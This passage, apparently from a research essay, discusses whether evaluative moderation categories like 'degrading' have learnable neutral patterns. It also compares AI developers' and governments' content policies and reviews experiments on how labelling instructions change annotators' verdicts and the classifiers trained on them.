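The second premise is plausible, but McDowell doesn't prove it. Väyrynen found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and he reads McDowell as showing only that supervenience leaves it possible. McDowell's supporting argument also applies very widely. It draws on Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule, as Croom describes in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. On McDowell's reading, even somebody who continues a series of numbers relies on inclinations acquired through teaching, which no independent formula captures. Yet a pocket calculator can keep adding two, so if evaluative terms resist codification only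 in the way that arithmetic does, this gives no reason to doubt that a classifier can learn to apply them.

### What finite people can learn

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to this line of thought in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They begin with how descriptive information changes people's verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that she did it to save a life, but return to our first judgment if we later learn that many more people died as a result.

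Their opponents were *particularists*, who deny that moral principles determine which acts are right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out the argument in four steps:

1. Two worlds that are alike in every natural respect are alike in every moral respect.
2. So there is a true statement of the form "if an action has N, it is right", where N is a list of natural descriptions (N1 or N2 or N3, and so on) that may never end.
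3. The descriptions on the list must have something in common.
4. A true statement that connects a common natural feature with rightness is a moral principle, so there are moral principles.

The third step is the controversial one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith defend it by pointing out that people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to actions they have never come across. Nobody could memorise an endless list of right actions, so learners must have picked up something those actions share.

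The shared feature can be complicated. Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common apart from being games, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that if some games share feature F1, others F2 and the rest F3, they all have the feature "F1 or F2 or F3". Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, distinguishes this from the trivial feature of being on a complete list of games. Similarly, a classifier that only stores its training posts has just a list, while one that has found something like F1, F2 and F3 can also label new posts.

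### Competence without a common feature

Tsu defends shapelessness with other explanations of how people learn concepts. One comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose work the particularist Jonathan Dancy used against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Her subjects recognized robins as birds faster than they did penguins. This suggests that people learn what typical birds are like and then count anything similar enough as a bird. Tsu also cites research on default reasoning, in which someone who knows the concept "bird" assumes that a bird flies until she learns that it is a penguin.

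Even if these theories undermine the claim that a concept's instances all share one feature, the concept can still be learned. Suppose a post is degrading if it has at least two of three features: it names a group, attributes a fault to people, or suggests keeping them away. One post has the first two features, another the last two, and a third the first and last. No feature appears in all three posts, but a program can easily check whether a post has at least two of them. It can also handle exceptions if it has enough examples of them.

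The philosopher Jay Garfield objected that people couldn't learn a common feature too complicated for anyone to state. Trained networks have weakened this objection, because they often learn patterns that their developers can't put into words. But the networks may need far more examples than a person does, so they don't show how people learn such patterns.

Tsu's most interesting reply, taken from McDowell, is that people may apply a moral word consistently because they share interests and reactions, rather than because the acts resemble one another. Tsu describes a grown man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. Chinese observers recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances and notice everything they have in common, and still not know why they are pious. He would presumably not know which other acts belong in the same category.

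Jackson, Pettit and Smith find it incredible that people could apply a word so consistently to acts that are "a mess" in every natural respect. Tsu answers with the example of jade, a word people use for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. But whether the two count as similar depends on how we measure similarity. A jeweller and a chemist would measure it differently, and Tsu complains that Jackson, Pettit and Smith never specify a measure. He claims only to have defended shapelessness against their objections, not to have proved it.

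### The price of irreducible thickness

Some philosophers hold that thick concepts are *irreducible*, meaning that nobody can analyse them into a neutral description plus a thin evaluation. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that the point about outsiders doesn't establish this view, because it refutes only the simplest analysis. On that analysis, an act is tactful if it has certain neutral features and is good because it has them, and those features alone pick out the tactful acts.

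Other analyses remain possible. For example, "tactful" might mean that an act is good because of *some* features related to other people's feelings, without specifying which ones. Identifying those features would then require moral inquiry. An outsider might in principle find the same features, though Roberts thinks this very unlikely.

To hold a distinct position, a believer in irreducible thickness has to accept a good deal more:

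- Thick concepts have no non-evaluative shape.
- Tactful acts need not all share even one neutral feature. Interrupting someone is usually impolite, but it can be tactful if it saves him from a blunder.
- Calling an act tactful evaluates it directly, without implying that it is good.
- No useful general principle specifies in advance which features make an act tactful. People have to evaluate each case, and a feature that counts in favour of tact in one case may count against it in another.

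An operator who accepted this account of "degrading" couldn't expect a longer definition to replace the moderators' judgment. Examples might help the moderators, but they would still have to evaluate each new post.

Roberts argues that two acts can share all their own neutral features and yet only one be tactful, because their surroundings differ. Supervenience is therefore guaranteed only for whole worlds. If the same is true of "degrading", the x in y = f(p, x) may have to include an unlimited amount of context. A classifier that sees only the post and the previous ten messages would then sometimes receive identical inputs with different correct labels, as would a classifier that isn't told which policy applies.

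### Classifications that outrun descriptions in general

Väyrynen grants that evaluative terms often *outrun* neutral descriptions, so that someone who knows only the neutral features of past cases can't reliably identify new ones. But he denies that this has anything to do with evaluation, since even "horse", "red" and "painful" are notoriously hard to define without relying on an understanding of horses, red or pain. Biologists have a similar difficulty when they classify parts of organisms. Knocking out a gene may not affect an animal's development, while removing a few cells may badly disrupt it, so a part's role in development needn't match any pattern in the genes.

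Software can recognise horses in photographs without being given a definition of "horse" in other terms. If other descriptions fail to capture "degrading" only in the way they fail to capture "horse", the lack of a neutral definition is no reason to think a machine can't learn it.

Roberts would distinguish "animal" from "tactful" because all animals share the non-evaluative property of being an animal, whereas tactful acts share an evaluative property. This difference matters a great deal to a theory of value, but it matters to a classifier only if evaluative properties are harder to detect from the available evidence. Their being evaluative doesn't by itself show that they are.

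Some terms also seem shapeless because their standards change with context. An old redwood is far older than an old bumblebee, so there is no age that "old" things have in common. Among redwoods, however, the old ones are those above some threshold. Väyrynen argues that many evaluative terms work the same way. What counts as a good philosopher varies, but if a hiring committee decides that clarity and originality matter more than rigour, its members can judge new candidates by that standard.

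A policy can set its own standard for "harassing". One forum might count five unwanted messages a day as harassment, while another might count a single message to someone who has asked for no further contact. Each forum's labels would then have a pattern, which a classifier given the policy text could follow if the text stated the standard. If the text only says "harassing", the classifier has to get the standard from somewhere else. A classifier's low scores on harassment could therefore result from an unstated standard, so they wouldn't show that the category has no pattern to learn.

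### Definitions, functions and learning

McDowell's claim that evaluative terms are shapeless is much weaker than the claim that no program could apply them. A category may have no short neutral definition and still correspond to a computable function. For example, if posts can have at most 500 characters, there are finitely many possible posts. If each has a fixed label, a table that lists every post with its label is a computable function, even if the labels follow no pattern. The same applies if the input also includes a limited amount of context, provided that the post and context together determine the label.

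Nobody could build such a table, so computability in this sense gives little reassurance. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) distinguishes being able to solve a moral problem effectively from being able to learn to solve it effectively. Learning is the harder requirement for a classifier to meet.

Suppose only ten different posts can be made on a forum. There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to label each of them as a violation or as permitted. After a learner has seen the labels of eight posts, four of these ways are still possible, and the ninth post is a violation in two of them. The examples alone therefore give the learner no reason to prefer either answer. To do better than guess, it has to treat some posts as similar to others before it sees their labels.

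This is another form of Tsu's question about the measure of similarity. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that successful learners must be responding to some pattern. But a pattern that is simple by one measure of similarity may look disordered by another, and McDowell can say that people acquire the relevant measure when they learn to care about what the insiders care about. The dispute is then about whether a machine could acquire a suitable measure without any access to the insiders' outlook.

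### Whether a language model is an outsider

Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi on people's moral judgments. It generalised well to new situations, although it also showed biases and inconsistencies. For example, it could distinguish helping a friend, which people generally approve of, from helping a friend spread fake news. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that critics thought the task impossible because morality is complex and open-ended. They also objected that an average of people's judgments can be wrong. This second objection is about which labels are correct, so it would apply even if Delphi predicted the average perfectly.

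A language model has presumably never felt degraded, so it seems to refute McDowell if it correctly identifies new degrading posts. A defender of McDowell can reply that the model succeeded because it absorbed the outlook from its training text, or at least enough of it to predict what insiders would say. That text includes an enormous amount of writing in which people complain of being degraded, accuse others of it and argue about whether the accusation is fair, and McDowell's outsider lacks this sort of guidance.

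Some evidence suggests that models learn evaluative structure. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which models arranged 15 ethical concepts along three dimensions. Several models separated positive concepts from negative ones, while others separated personal character from justice. The study concludes that models can build such schemes from their training text instead of just choosing a known one. However, arranging words is much easier than applying them to hard cases.

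Other researchers doubt that models have learned much. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) attributes models' answers to moral questions mainly to pattern matching and imitation. It cites a 2023 study by Simmons in which models tailored their moral justifications to the political identity suggested in the prompt, and other work in which models scored lower on a moral reasoning test when the language or the prompt changed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models can overlook violations of human values and judge similar cases inconsistently.

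Simmons's result is weaker evidence against absorption than it looks. A person who can argue as a conservative or as a liberal on request isn't an outsider to either view in McDowell's sense, even if she holds neither. The models' sensitivity to irrelevant changes of wording is stronger evidence, because somebody who understood why an act was cruel should still recognise the cruelty when the description is reworded. But much of this evidence comes from models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

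### A result that would tell the two apart

A high score from an ordinary language model fits both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers could train one model on a body of text and another on the same text with all praise, blame and discussion of how people ought to treat each other removed. They could then give both models the same labelled examples of open insults and test them on something different, such as the polite remark about renting.

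If the filtered model caught up once it had enough labelled examples, it would have learned the term from outside, and McDowell's second premise would be false for that term. If it did well on new insults but kept failing on unfamiliar kinds of degrading post, that would support him. The filter would also remove a great deal of ordinary information about social life, so researchers would need a comparison. They could remove discussions of pain from a third copy of the training data, train a model on that copy, and test it on "painful". A similar failure would favour Väyrynen's view that the problem is not specific to evaluation.

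The filtering would be very hard to do well. A novelist can convey that an act is cruel without evaluative words, by describing how the victim behaves afterwards. If the filtered model succeeded, McDowell's defenders could always say that some of the outlook had got through the filter.

Another method avoids this difficulty by looking for the neutral pattern itself. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), a neural network predicted people's moral judgments better than a simpler model built from explicit principles. The researchers examined the problems on which the network did better, derived six further principles from them and added these to the simpler model. Its accuracy rose to 77.1 per cent, which almost closed the gap.

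Researchers could try the same with "degrading", using only principles that an outsider could apply. If a manageable list of neutral features matched the insiders' judgments on unfamiliar kinds of post, the term would have a non-evaluative pattern. This would be true regardless of what the network was trained on before it helped to find the list. Failure would be harder to interpret, since a feature they hadn't tried might work.

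## Comparisons of policy texts across developers and jurisdictions

If companies and governments all prohibited much the same content under different names, a classifier trained on one policy would work for the others once someone matched the names. Reading the policies side by side is an easy way to check whether their prohibitions are that similar.

### Coding 24 documents by hand

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and mainland China with 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read each document line by line, listed every risk it explicitly mentioned, and reworded the entries so that overlapping ones matched. They avoided using language models, which might have invented entries. Their taxonomy has four levels: 4 broad areas, 16 groups, 45 categories and 314 specific risks.

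Matching the entries took some judgment. OpenAI then prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice "without review by a qualified professional", while Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited practising law, medicine, accounting and other professions without a licence. The researchers recorded legal, medical and financial advice as risks covered by both companies, and accounting as a risk covered only by Google. This classification is reasonable, but it omits a difference between the rules. A licensed doctor who forwards a chatbot's advice to a patient without reading it breaks OpenAI's rule but not Google's, because she has a licence.

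The total of 314 also depends on how the researchers counted. They paired each of three discriminatory activities with each of 20 protected characteristics, which produced 60 risks. If one policy had mentioned another characteristic, the total would have risen by three. They also paired privacy violations with types of data, which produced another 72 risks. Together, these 132 pairs make up 42 per cent of the taxonomy.

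### Shared names and different details

The researchers sorted the company policies into 13 sets. All 13 mentioned harassment, two types of privacy risk and a catch-all category for other unlawful activities. Only Baidu's user agreement did not mention child sexual abuse material. Four categories, including offensive language and disrupting social order, appeared only in the policies of Baidu and DeepSeek, the two Chinese companies in the study.

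The policies differed more in the details. Under harassment, the taxonomy lists 11 specific risks, such as threats, trolling and publishing someone's private information, and no company covered more than six. Two policies that each cover six must share at least one, but the other five could all differ.

The category "celebrating suffering" varied even more. The Canadian company Cohere prohibited belittling the victims of violent events, the French company Mistral prohibited denying well-documented atrocities, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu prohibited whitewashing wars of aggression. A post that praises an invasion without mentioning anyone who died in it fits the Chinese wording, but the other two policies don't obviously cover it.

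Government rules overlapped less than company policies did. In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark on the taxonomy and reported that EU, US and Chinese rules shared seven categories. *AIR 2024* also gives the number as seven, but it names ten categories, and *AIR-BENCH 2024* lists six. The six on both lists are automated decisions, unsafe autonomous systems, advice in regulated fields, misrepresentation, privacy violations and discrimination.

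Hate speech and self-harm are on neither list, but this doesn't mean the three governments disagree about them. The study coded rules about AI and data and left out general criminal law, which contains most of European countries' hate speech offences.

Each jurisdiction also had categories of its own. Disrupting social order, which includes subverting state authority and damaging state interests, appeared only in Chinese rules. Only the EU's AI Act covered systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". According to *AIR 2024*, only the American document, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, listed harm to workers. Another paper, by Zeng and colleagues, attributes that category to the AI Act as well, although much the same team wrote both papers.

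### When a decree ends

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The order had said that AI should not be used to worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance of workers or cause harmful disruption to the labour force. In Epstein's terms, the revocation removed the category's anchor. If an employer used AI to watch staff in the same way before and after the revocation, the staff would be no better or worse off, but the employer's conduct would no longer fall under a category in federal AI policy.

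The order also mentioned child sexual abuse material, but revoking the order did not change that material's legal status, because criminal statutes prohibit it independently. How easily a government can abolish a category therefore depends on how many rules support it. A classifier's developers would need to know how many rules support each category to predict which of their labels might soon be out of date.

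The order also probably never prohibited harm to workers, though *AIR 2024* describes it as doing so. It mainly gave instructions to federal agencies, and its sentence about workers stated a principle that no private employer could be fined for ignoring. The researchers coded each mention of a risk the same way, which put principles and criminal prohibitions on one list. They did notice this problem in EU law. They found 23 categories in the AI Act and the EU's data protection law together, but only seven came with binding requirements, and most of the others were in recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's aims.

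None of the company policies mentioned the category "disempowering workers" in 2024, but some now cover parts of it. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review its models' recommendations about hiring, pay, shifts and discipline before anyone acts on them. OpenAI prohibits inferring employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Neither company has an entry with the category's name, so a search for that name would miss both rules.

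### Two categories in current policies

The table compares the *Terms of Use* (2026) of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, last updated in March, with the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. It shows what the three policies cover under hate speech and political content, and the law on each.

| | Hate speech | Political content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "hateful behavior" and discrimination; names eight protected attributes, including caste | deception about candidates or voting, fake officials, voter suppression |
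| OpenAI | "hate-based violence"; names no protected groups | campaigning, lobbying, election interference, discouraging people from voting |
| DeepSeek | hateful, offensive or discriminatory content; names seven traits, including age | no entry |
| Exceptions | none in these entries | Anthropic: none in its election entry, though its impersonation rule exempts disclosed parody, satire and fiction; OpenAI: internal campaign work and speeches that a person will deliver |
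| US law | the First Amendment protects most of it | the First Amendment protects most of it |
| EU law | member states must criminalise public incitement to hatred over race, religion or national or ethnic origin | political advertisements must carry labels |
| Chinese rules | AI services must not produce ethnic hatred or discrimination | AI services must not produce content that incites subversion of state power |

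The three companies' policies treat the Eastwick post differently. OpenAI's policy has no entry on hate speech, and a mild insult to a town is hardly violence, so the post is probably allowed unless it counts as harassment. Anthropic's list of attributes includes national origin but not home towns, though the list begins with "including" and so may not be complete. DeepSeek doesn't mention regions either, but it prohibits content that is "offensive" or may "embarrass or upset another", which is broad enough to cover the post and many other kinds of content.

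China's current standard for generative AI services would cover the post more directly because it lists regional discrimination. It replaced the 2024 document that the AIR researchers coded but has the same number of risk types.

The companies differ even more on politics. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A volunteer may ask ChatGPT to help with a speech she will give at a rally, but she breaks the rule if she asks it to turn the speech into text messages for different groups of voters, even if she checks every message before sending it. American law doesn't require this restriction. OpenAI says the restriction is meant to give the public and governments time to adapt to AI.

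Anthropic mostly prohibits deception instead. Its entry on elections would not clearly forbid the volunteer's messages if they were truthful and disclosed that AI had written them. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* reports that the company previously banned all campaign and lobbying content.

In China, the main concern is the state's authority rather than fairness between candidates. DeepSeek's *User Agreement* from the service's alpha test prohibited users from prompting the model for content that subverted state power, damaged the honour of the state or undermined national unity. The current English terms omit all three from their list of prohibited content, but Chinese rules still require the company to keep such content out of its services in mainland China. The English terms also allow DeepSeek to filter risks and keep databases of illegal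 content to comply with the law, and state that features may differ between countries.

Some rules even conflict. Chinese rules require providers to identify and block content that incites subversion, while Anthropic forbids using its models to identify content "to censor on behalf of a government organization". A contractor who used Claude to find subversive posts for a ministry would therefore break Anthropic's policy by doing the kind of sorting that Chinese rules require.

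A company's global policy can also adopt wording from one jurisdiction's law. Anthropic now prohibits practices that exploit people "based on age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation". In 2024, almost exactly the same phrase appeared only in the EU's AI Act. The Act's ban has applied since February 2025, and Anthropic's rule applies to users everywhere. The similarity makes copying likely, though the texts alone can't prove it. The phrase may also have a different scope in Anthropic's policy, which lists it under fraud and gives pyramid schemes and predatory lending as examples, whereas the Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways.

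### A leaflet in France and in Ohio

France's Gayssot Act of 1990 makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust in public, while in the United States the First Amendment protects the same statement. If a user in Lyon and another in Ohio each ask an AI system for a leaflet denying the Holocaust and hand out copies in the street, only the user in Lyon commits a crime.

Anthropic tells users not to violate laws "in your jurisdiction". Under that clause, the two identical leaflets have different statuses, so a classifier for illegal activity would need to know where the user is. In the notation y = f(p, x), the policy p is the same for both users, so x has to include the country. Anthropic also prohibits misleading information about events, which presumably covers the leaflet in both places. A leaflet can therefore get the same overall label everywhere even though its label for illegal activity varies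 by country.

Companies can avoid variation between jurisdictions by setting their own standard. Anthropic counts anyone under 18 as a minor "regardless of jurisdiction". DeepSeek prohibits chatbots that pose as someone under 18 "or the minimum age required in your country", so the personas it prohibits may depend on local law.

### Missing names, different coverage and different enforcement

These examples involve three kinds of difference that create different problems for a classifier.

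Some policies lack a category that others include. OpenAI has no entry on hate speech, so a classifier trained on its list would have no hate speech label. The content may still be prohibited under another heading. For instance, a stream of racist messages to one person is harassment under OpenAI's policy. In 2024, Mistral had no entries on political or economic harms and relied on a broad ban on illegal content. Counting headings would make such a policy look more permissive than it is.

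Sometimes two policies use the same name for different things. The AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's rule has the same limits, but Anthropic's applies in every setting. A shop that used cameras to guess its customers' moods would break Anthropic's rule on emotion recognition but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI's separate rule on classifying people by biometric data might apply. Merging examples labelled under the two rules would therefore produce contradictory labels for the shop. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) both point out the same problem in research datasets.

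Developers can enforce two rules differently even when the rules cover the same content. In 2024, Google's general AI policy and its policy for Gemma described security and operational risks in the same words. Google can suspend someone who breaks the general policy on its own platform. But anyone can download Gemma and run it on a private computer, where Google has no account to suspend and usually cannot tell what the model is doing.

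Penalties and reporting differ among online services too. DeepSeek may set a deadline for a user to correct a violation, bar the user from registering again, and claim compensation for its losses. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse, while Anthropic promises to tell the "relevant authorities".

How a company enforces a rule affects the records it accumulates but not, at least on the collective acceptance account, which posts violate the rule. If two companies had identical rules, but one suspended people after a first violation and the other gave three warnings first, a model trained to predict suspensions would learn different things from each company's records.

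### How far the words settle the labels

Zeng and colleagues tested whether models behaved as their developers' policies suggested. They wrote 5,694 risky prompts covering all 314 categories, sent them to 22 models, and had GPT-4o judge whether each model refused. GPT-4o's scores agreed closely with those of five of the researchers on the 1,716 answers checked. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

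The overall refusal rate ranged from 15 per cent for Databricks' DBRX Instruct to 89 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 models refused more than 90 per cent of prompts in most categories mentioned in Anthropic's policy, but fewer than 20 per cent of requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law. OpenAI's models also refused relatively few of these requests.

OpenAI allowed tailored advice if a qualified professional reviewed it, but a prompt doesn't show whether anyone will. The benchmark counts an answer as a failure either way, so the low rates for advice don't show that the models failed to follow the policies. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the model as the entire system, with no people or further checks around it.

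They also found that newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10 per cent of prompts about military uses, and they linked this to OpenAI's decision to drop "military and warfare" from its policy in January 2024. The link is doubtful because OpenAI had released one of those versions in November 2023, while the old policy was still in force. Refusals had also fallen across the policy's categories overall, from above 60 per cent to below 40. OpenAI may have decided to relax its rules before it published the new ones, or it may have made the model more compliant for unrelated reasons.

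Different readers may apply the same policy text differently. Mo and colleagues gave one list of 15 harm categories to three language models from different companies and asked them to label 32,460 samples, mostly prompts and conversations, as safe or as violating one or more of the categories. All three models agreed fully on 20,133 samples, or 62 per cent. People decided the labels for the other 12,327.

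## Labelling experiments: judging facts and judging violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label content differently when asked whether it has a certain feature than when asked whether it breaks a rule against that feature. For example, a forum could get different answers if it asked its labellers whether a post insults people over where they come from than if it asked whether the post breaks a rule that prohibits exactly those insults.

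### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four short codes based on real ones. An item breaks a code if it has any of the three features listed. The last column shows the percentage of answers that amounted to a violation when labellers judged the features, minus the percentage when they judged the rule.

| Code | Features that break it | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | under 8 |
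| School meals | high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 |
| Dogs in an apartment building | large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 |
| Forum comments | negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | under 8 |

For each code, the team chose 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people judged each item in each condition, and nobody worked in more than one condition for the same code. Labellers in the *factual* group never saw the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. Labellers in the *rule* group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer.

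The rule group found fewer violations under all four codes. For a typical item, the share of labellers finding a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points under the clothing and comments codes and about 20 under the meals and dogs codes. These figures are larger than those in the table because they ignore the direction of each difference and so include chance variation. Two groups of 20 drawn from the same evenly divided population would differ by 12.5 points on average. The figures in the table measure the effect better because chance differences in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

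The comment code most resembles a usage policy, but it has the weakest evidence for individual items. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on only 3.5 per cent of comments, compared with 37.8 per cent of meals. Chance alone could produce the 3.5 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level the team used. The average gap for comments is still statistically significant, because averaging over 2,000 items makes small differences detectable.

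The team tested whether a lack of context explained the factual group's answers, since "high skin exposure" may mean one thing at the beach and another in an office. They asked a third group the factual questions but also told them the purpose, such as whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The gap remained under all four codes, and for comments the share of items with significantly different verdicts rose from about 4 to 10 per cent.

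### What the labels did to models

The team then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the rule group's verdicts on new items. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were less accurate and more often flagged items that the rule group had allowed. On average, the loss in accuracy was as large as that from adding 20 to 40 per cent label noise to the training data or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of it.

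Switching to the rule group's labels improved a small language model's accuracy on comments by 5.5 per cent, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model improved it by only 2.1 per cent. Results for comments varied considerably between training runs, so not every comparison was statistically significant. Both models are old, but a more capable one wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, since it might reproduce the factual labels more exactly.

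This test treats the rule group's verdicts as correct. Balagopalan and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that such systems are supposed to judge as people would. Someone who thought the rule group was too lenient would say the other models were missing violations.

### Reluctance to accuse

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong verdict could harm somebody, while a wrong factual answer only misdescribes a photograph.

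Suppose a labeller thinks there is a probability *q* that a skirt counts as short. Let *m* be how bad she considers it to miss a violation, and *w* how bad it is to find one wrongly. She should answer yes if

q × m > (1 − q) × w, or equivalently q > w / (m + w)

If both mistakes are equally bad, a labeller needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. If a wrong accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, she needs to be more than 67 per cent sure. A labeller who is 60 per cent sure would then call the skirt short in the factual group but let it pass in the rule group.

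The team offers this only as one interpretation. Researchers could test it by telling labellers what penalty follows a violation and checking whether they find fewer violations when the penalty is harsher.

A simpler explanation is that the factual group had three chances to report a violation. If 10 per cent of labellers see each feature, and they are different people each time, 30 per cent of the verdicts will be violations. The rule group marked 11 of the 12 features less often, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because someone who has just said that a meal complies would contradict herself by marking it as sugary. However, the team also had some people assess the features before judging the rule, and their verdicts did not differ significantly, which makes this explanation less likely.

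The design has other limits. The labellers were crowd workers in the United States and Canada, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The codes were simple and left out intention, which many hate speech rules consider. The researchers selected items that arguably had at least one feature, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary traffic, where most items are clearly harmless. The judgments also had no real consequences, such as a dog owner losing a flat. Real penalties might make people more cautious about finding a violation, though a moderator whose employer punishes missed violations might become less cautious.

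### Personal views and a written standard

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, draw a different distinction. *Descriptive* labelling records what each person thinks, while *prescriptive* labelling has everybody apply one written standard. A company needs descriptive labels to learn what its users find hateful and prescriptive labels to enforce its policy. Röttger and colleagues complain that many dataset creators didn't choose between the two, and that the resulting datasets serve neither purpose well.

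They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

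*Fleiss' kappa* measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. In the first group, chance would produce 67.4 per cent agreement, so the actual 73.9 per cent gives a kappa of only (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or 0.20.

The short definition didn't help. People who received it seem to have relied on their own views, so when a policy defines a category in one sentence, labels based on it may reflect the labellers' views rather than the policy.

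Balagopalan and colleagues say that both of Röttger's kinds of labelling are factual in their sense of the word. Even the group with detailed guidelines judged whether a tweet met the criteria for hate speech, not whether it broke a rule. The distinction is fairly small, because a policy's criteria for hate speech make up most of its rule against it. Still, the two experiments measure different things. Guidelines could make all 20 people in a group agree, and a second group asked about violations could agree just as closely on a more lenient standard.

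### Disagreement between groups

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, studied how Arab readers apply the rules of an American platform. They collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten annotators from Arab countries judged each post, first against a translated summary of Facebook's standards and then by their own opinion. The annotators didn't know that the posts came from Facebook or that the company had removed them.

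Raters found a breach of the standards in only 40.6 per cent of judgments and personally favoured removal in 28.8 per cent. Kappa was 0.52 for the standards and 0.37 for personal opinions. A written standard again increased agreement, but kappa remained well below the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues obtained.

The annotators usually recognised attacks on religious or ethnic groups, including Jews, as breaches, even when they would have left the post up. They were much less likely to see a breach in posts supporting Palestinian resistance, some of which praised Hamas or its founder. The summary prohibited praise for groups "engaged in terrorist activity". Two people could agree on what a post says and still disagree about whether the group it praises fits that description. Magdy and colleagues consider two possible explanations, that Facebook misapplied its standards and that the annotators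 misunderstood them.

The posts came from volunteers recruited through a researcher's own Facebook account, and 93 per cent of these volunteers considered Facebook highly biased, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often Facebook wrongly removes Arabic posts in general. No one from outside the Arab world labelled the posts, so we don't know whether other readers would have judged them differently.

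Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, compared groups directly, though only within the United States. They analysed judgments by 16,221 people on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For the same comments, the probability of wanting removal was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men. It was 0.39 for Asian, 0.35 for Black and 0.33 for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents.

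Women and Asian respondents wanted more comments removed even though they didn't rate the comments as more toxic. As in the experiment with the four codes, people's judgments of an item didn't determine what they thought should be done about it. But these respondents gave their own views, so the differences don't show that the groups would apply a written policy differently.

Small differences can still matter once a platform acts on them. Chen and Lee simulated moderation teams and found that a team with 10 per cent men would remove 22.5 per cent of the toxicity that women perceived, while a team with 90 per cent men would remove 12 per cent.

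Harm ratings seem to depend less on who does the labelling than on the prompt being labelled. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts for AI systems. Features of the prompts explained about 27 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 per cent, or 7 per cent when the model included combinations of traits. The prompts ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, which raises the share explained by prompt features, but many were borderline cases.

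Outsiders sometimes underestimate harm and sometimes overestimate it. According to *ModelCitizens* (2025), they rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but content about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. A platform couldn't correct both errors just by telling its labellers to be stricter.

### Is a violation more than the listed features?

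Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging violations is a "holistic process" that doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. But their experiment doesn't show that a violation must be something more than the presence of the listed features.

A juror may think a defendant probably committed a theft and still vote to acquit, because she needs to be surer before she convicts. Her vote doesn't imply that being guilty of theft involves more than having committed it. If labellers are reluctant to accuse for the same reason, both groups could accept that a violation is just the presence of the features.

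Alternatively, the meaning of the words may depend on context. "High sugar content" could set a stricter standard in a rule that bans meals than in a description of them, just as "old" means something different for redwoods and bumblebees. A violation would then still consist of the listed features, but the factual group would have reported slightly different ones. The gap remained when people were told the setting, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, although the third group still didn't know that a feature would count as a violation.

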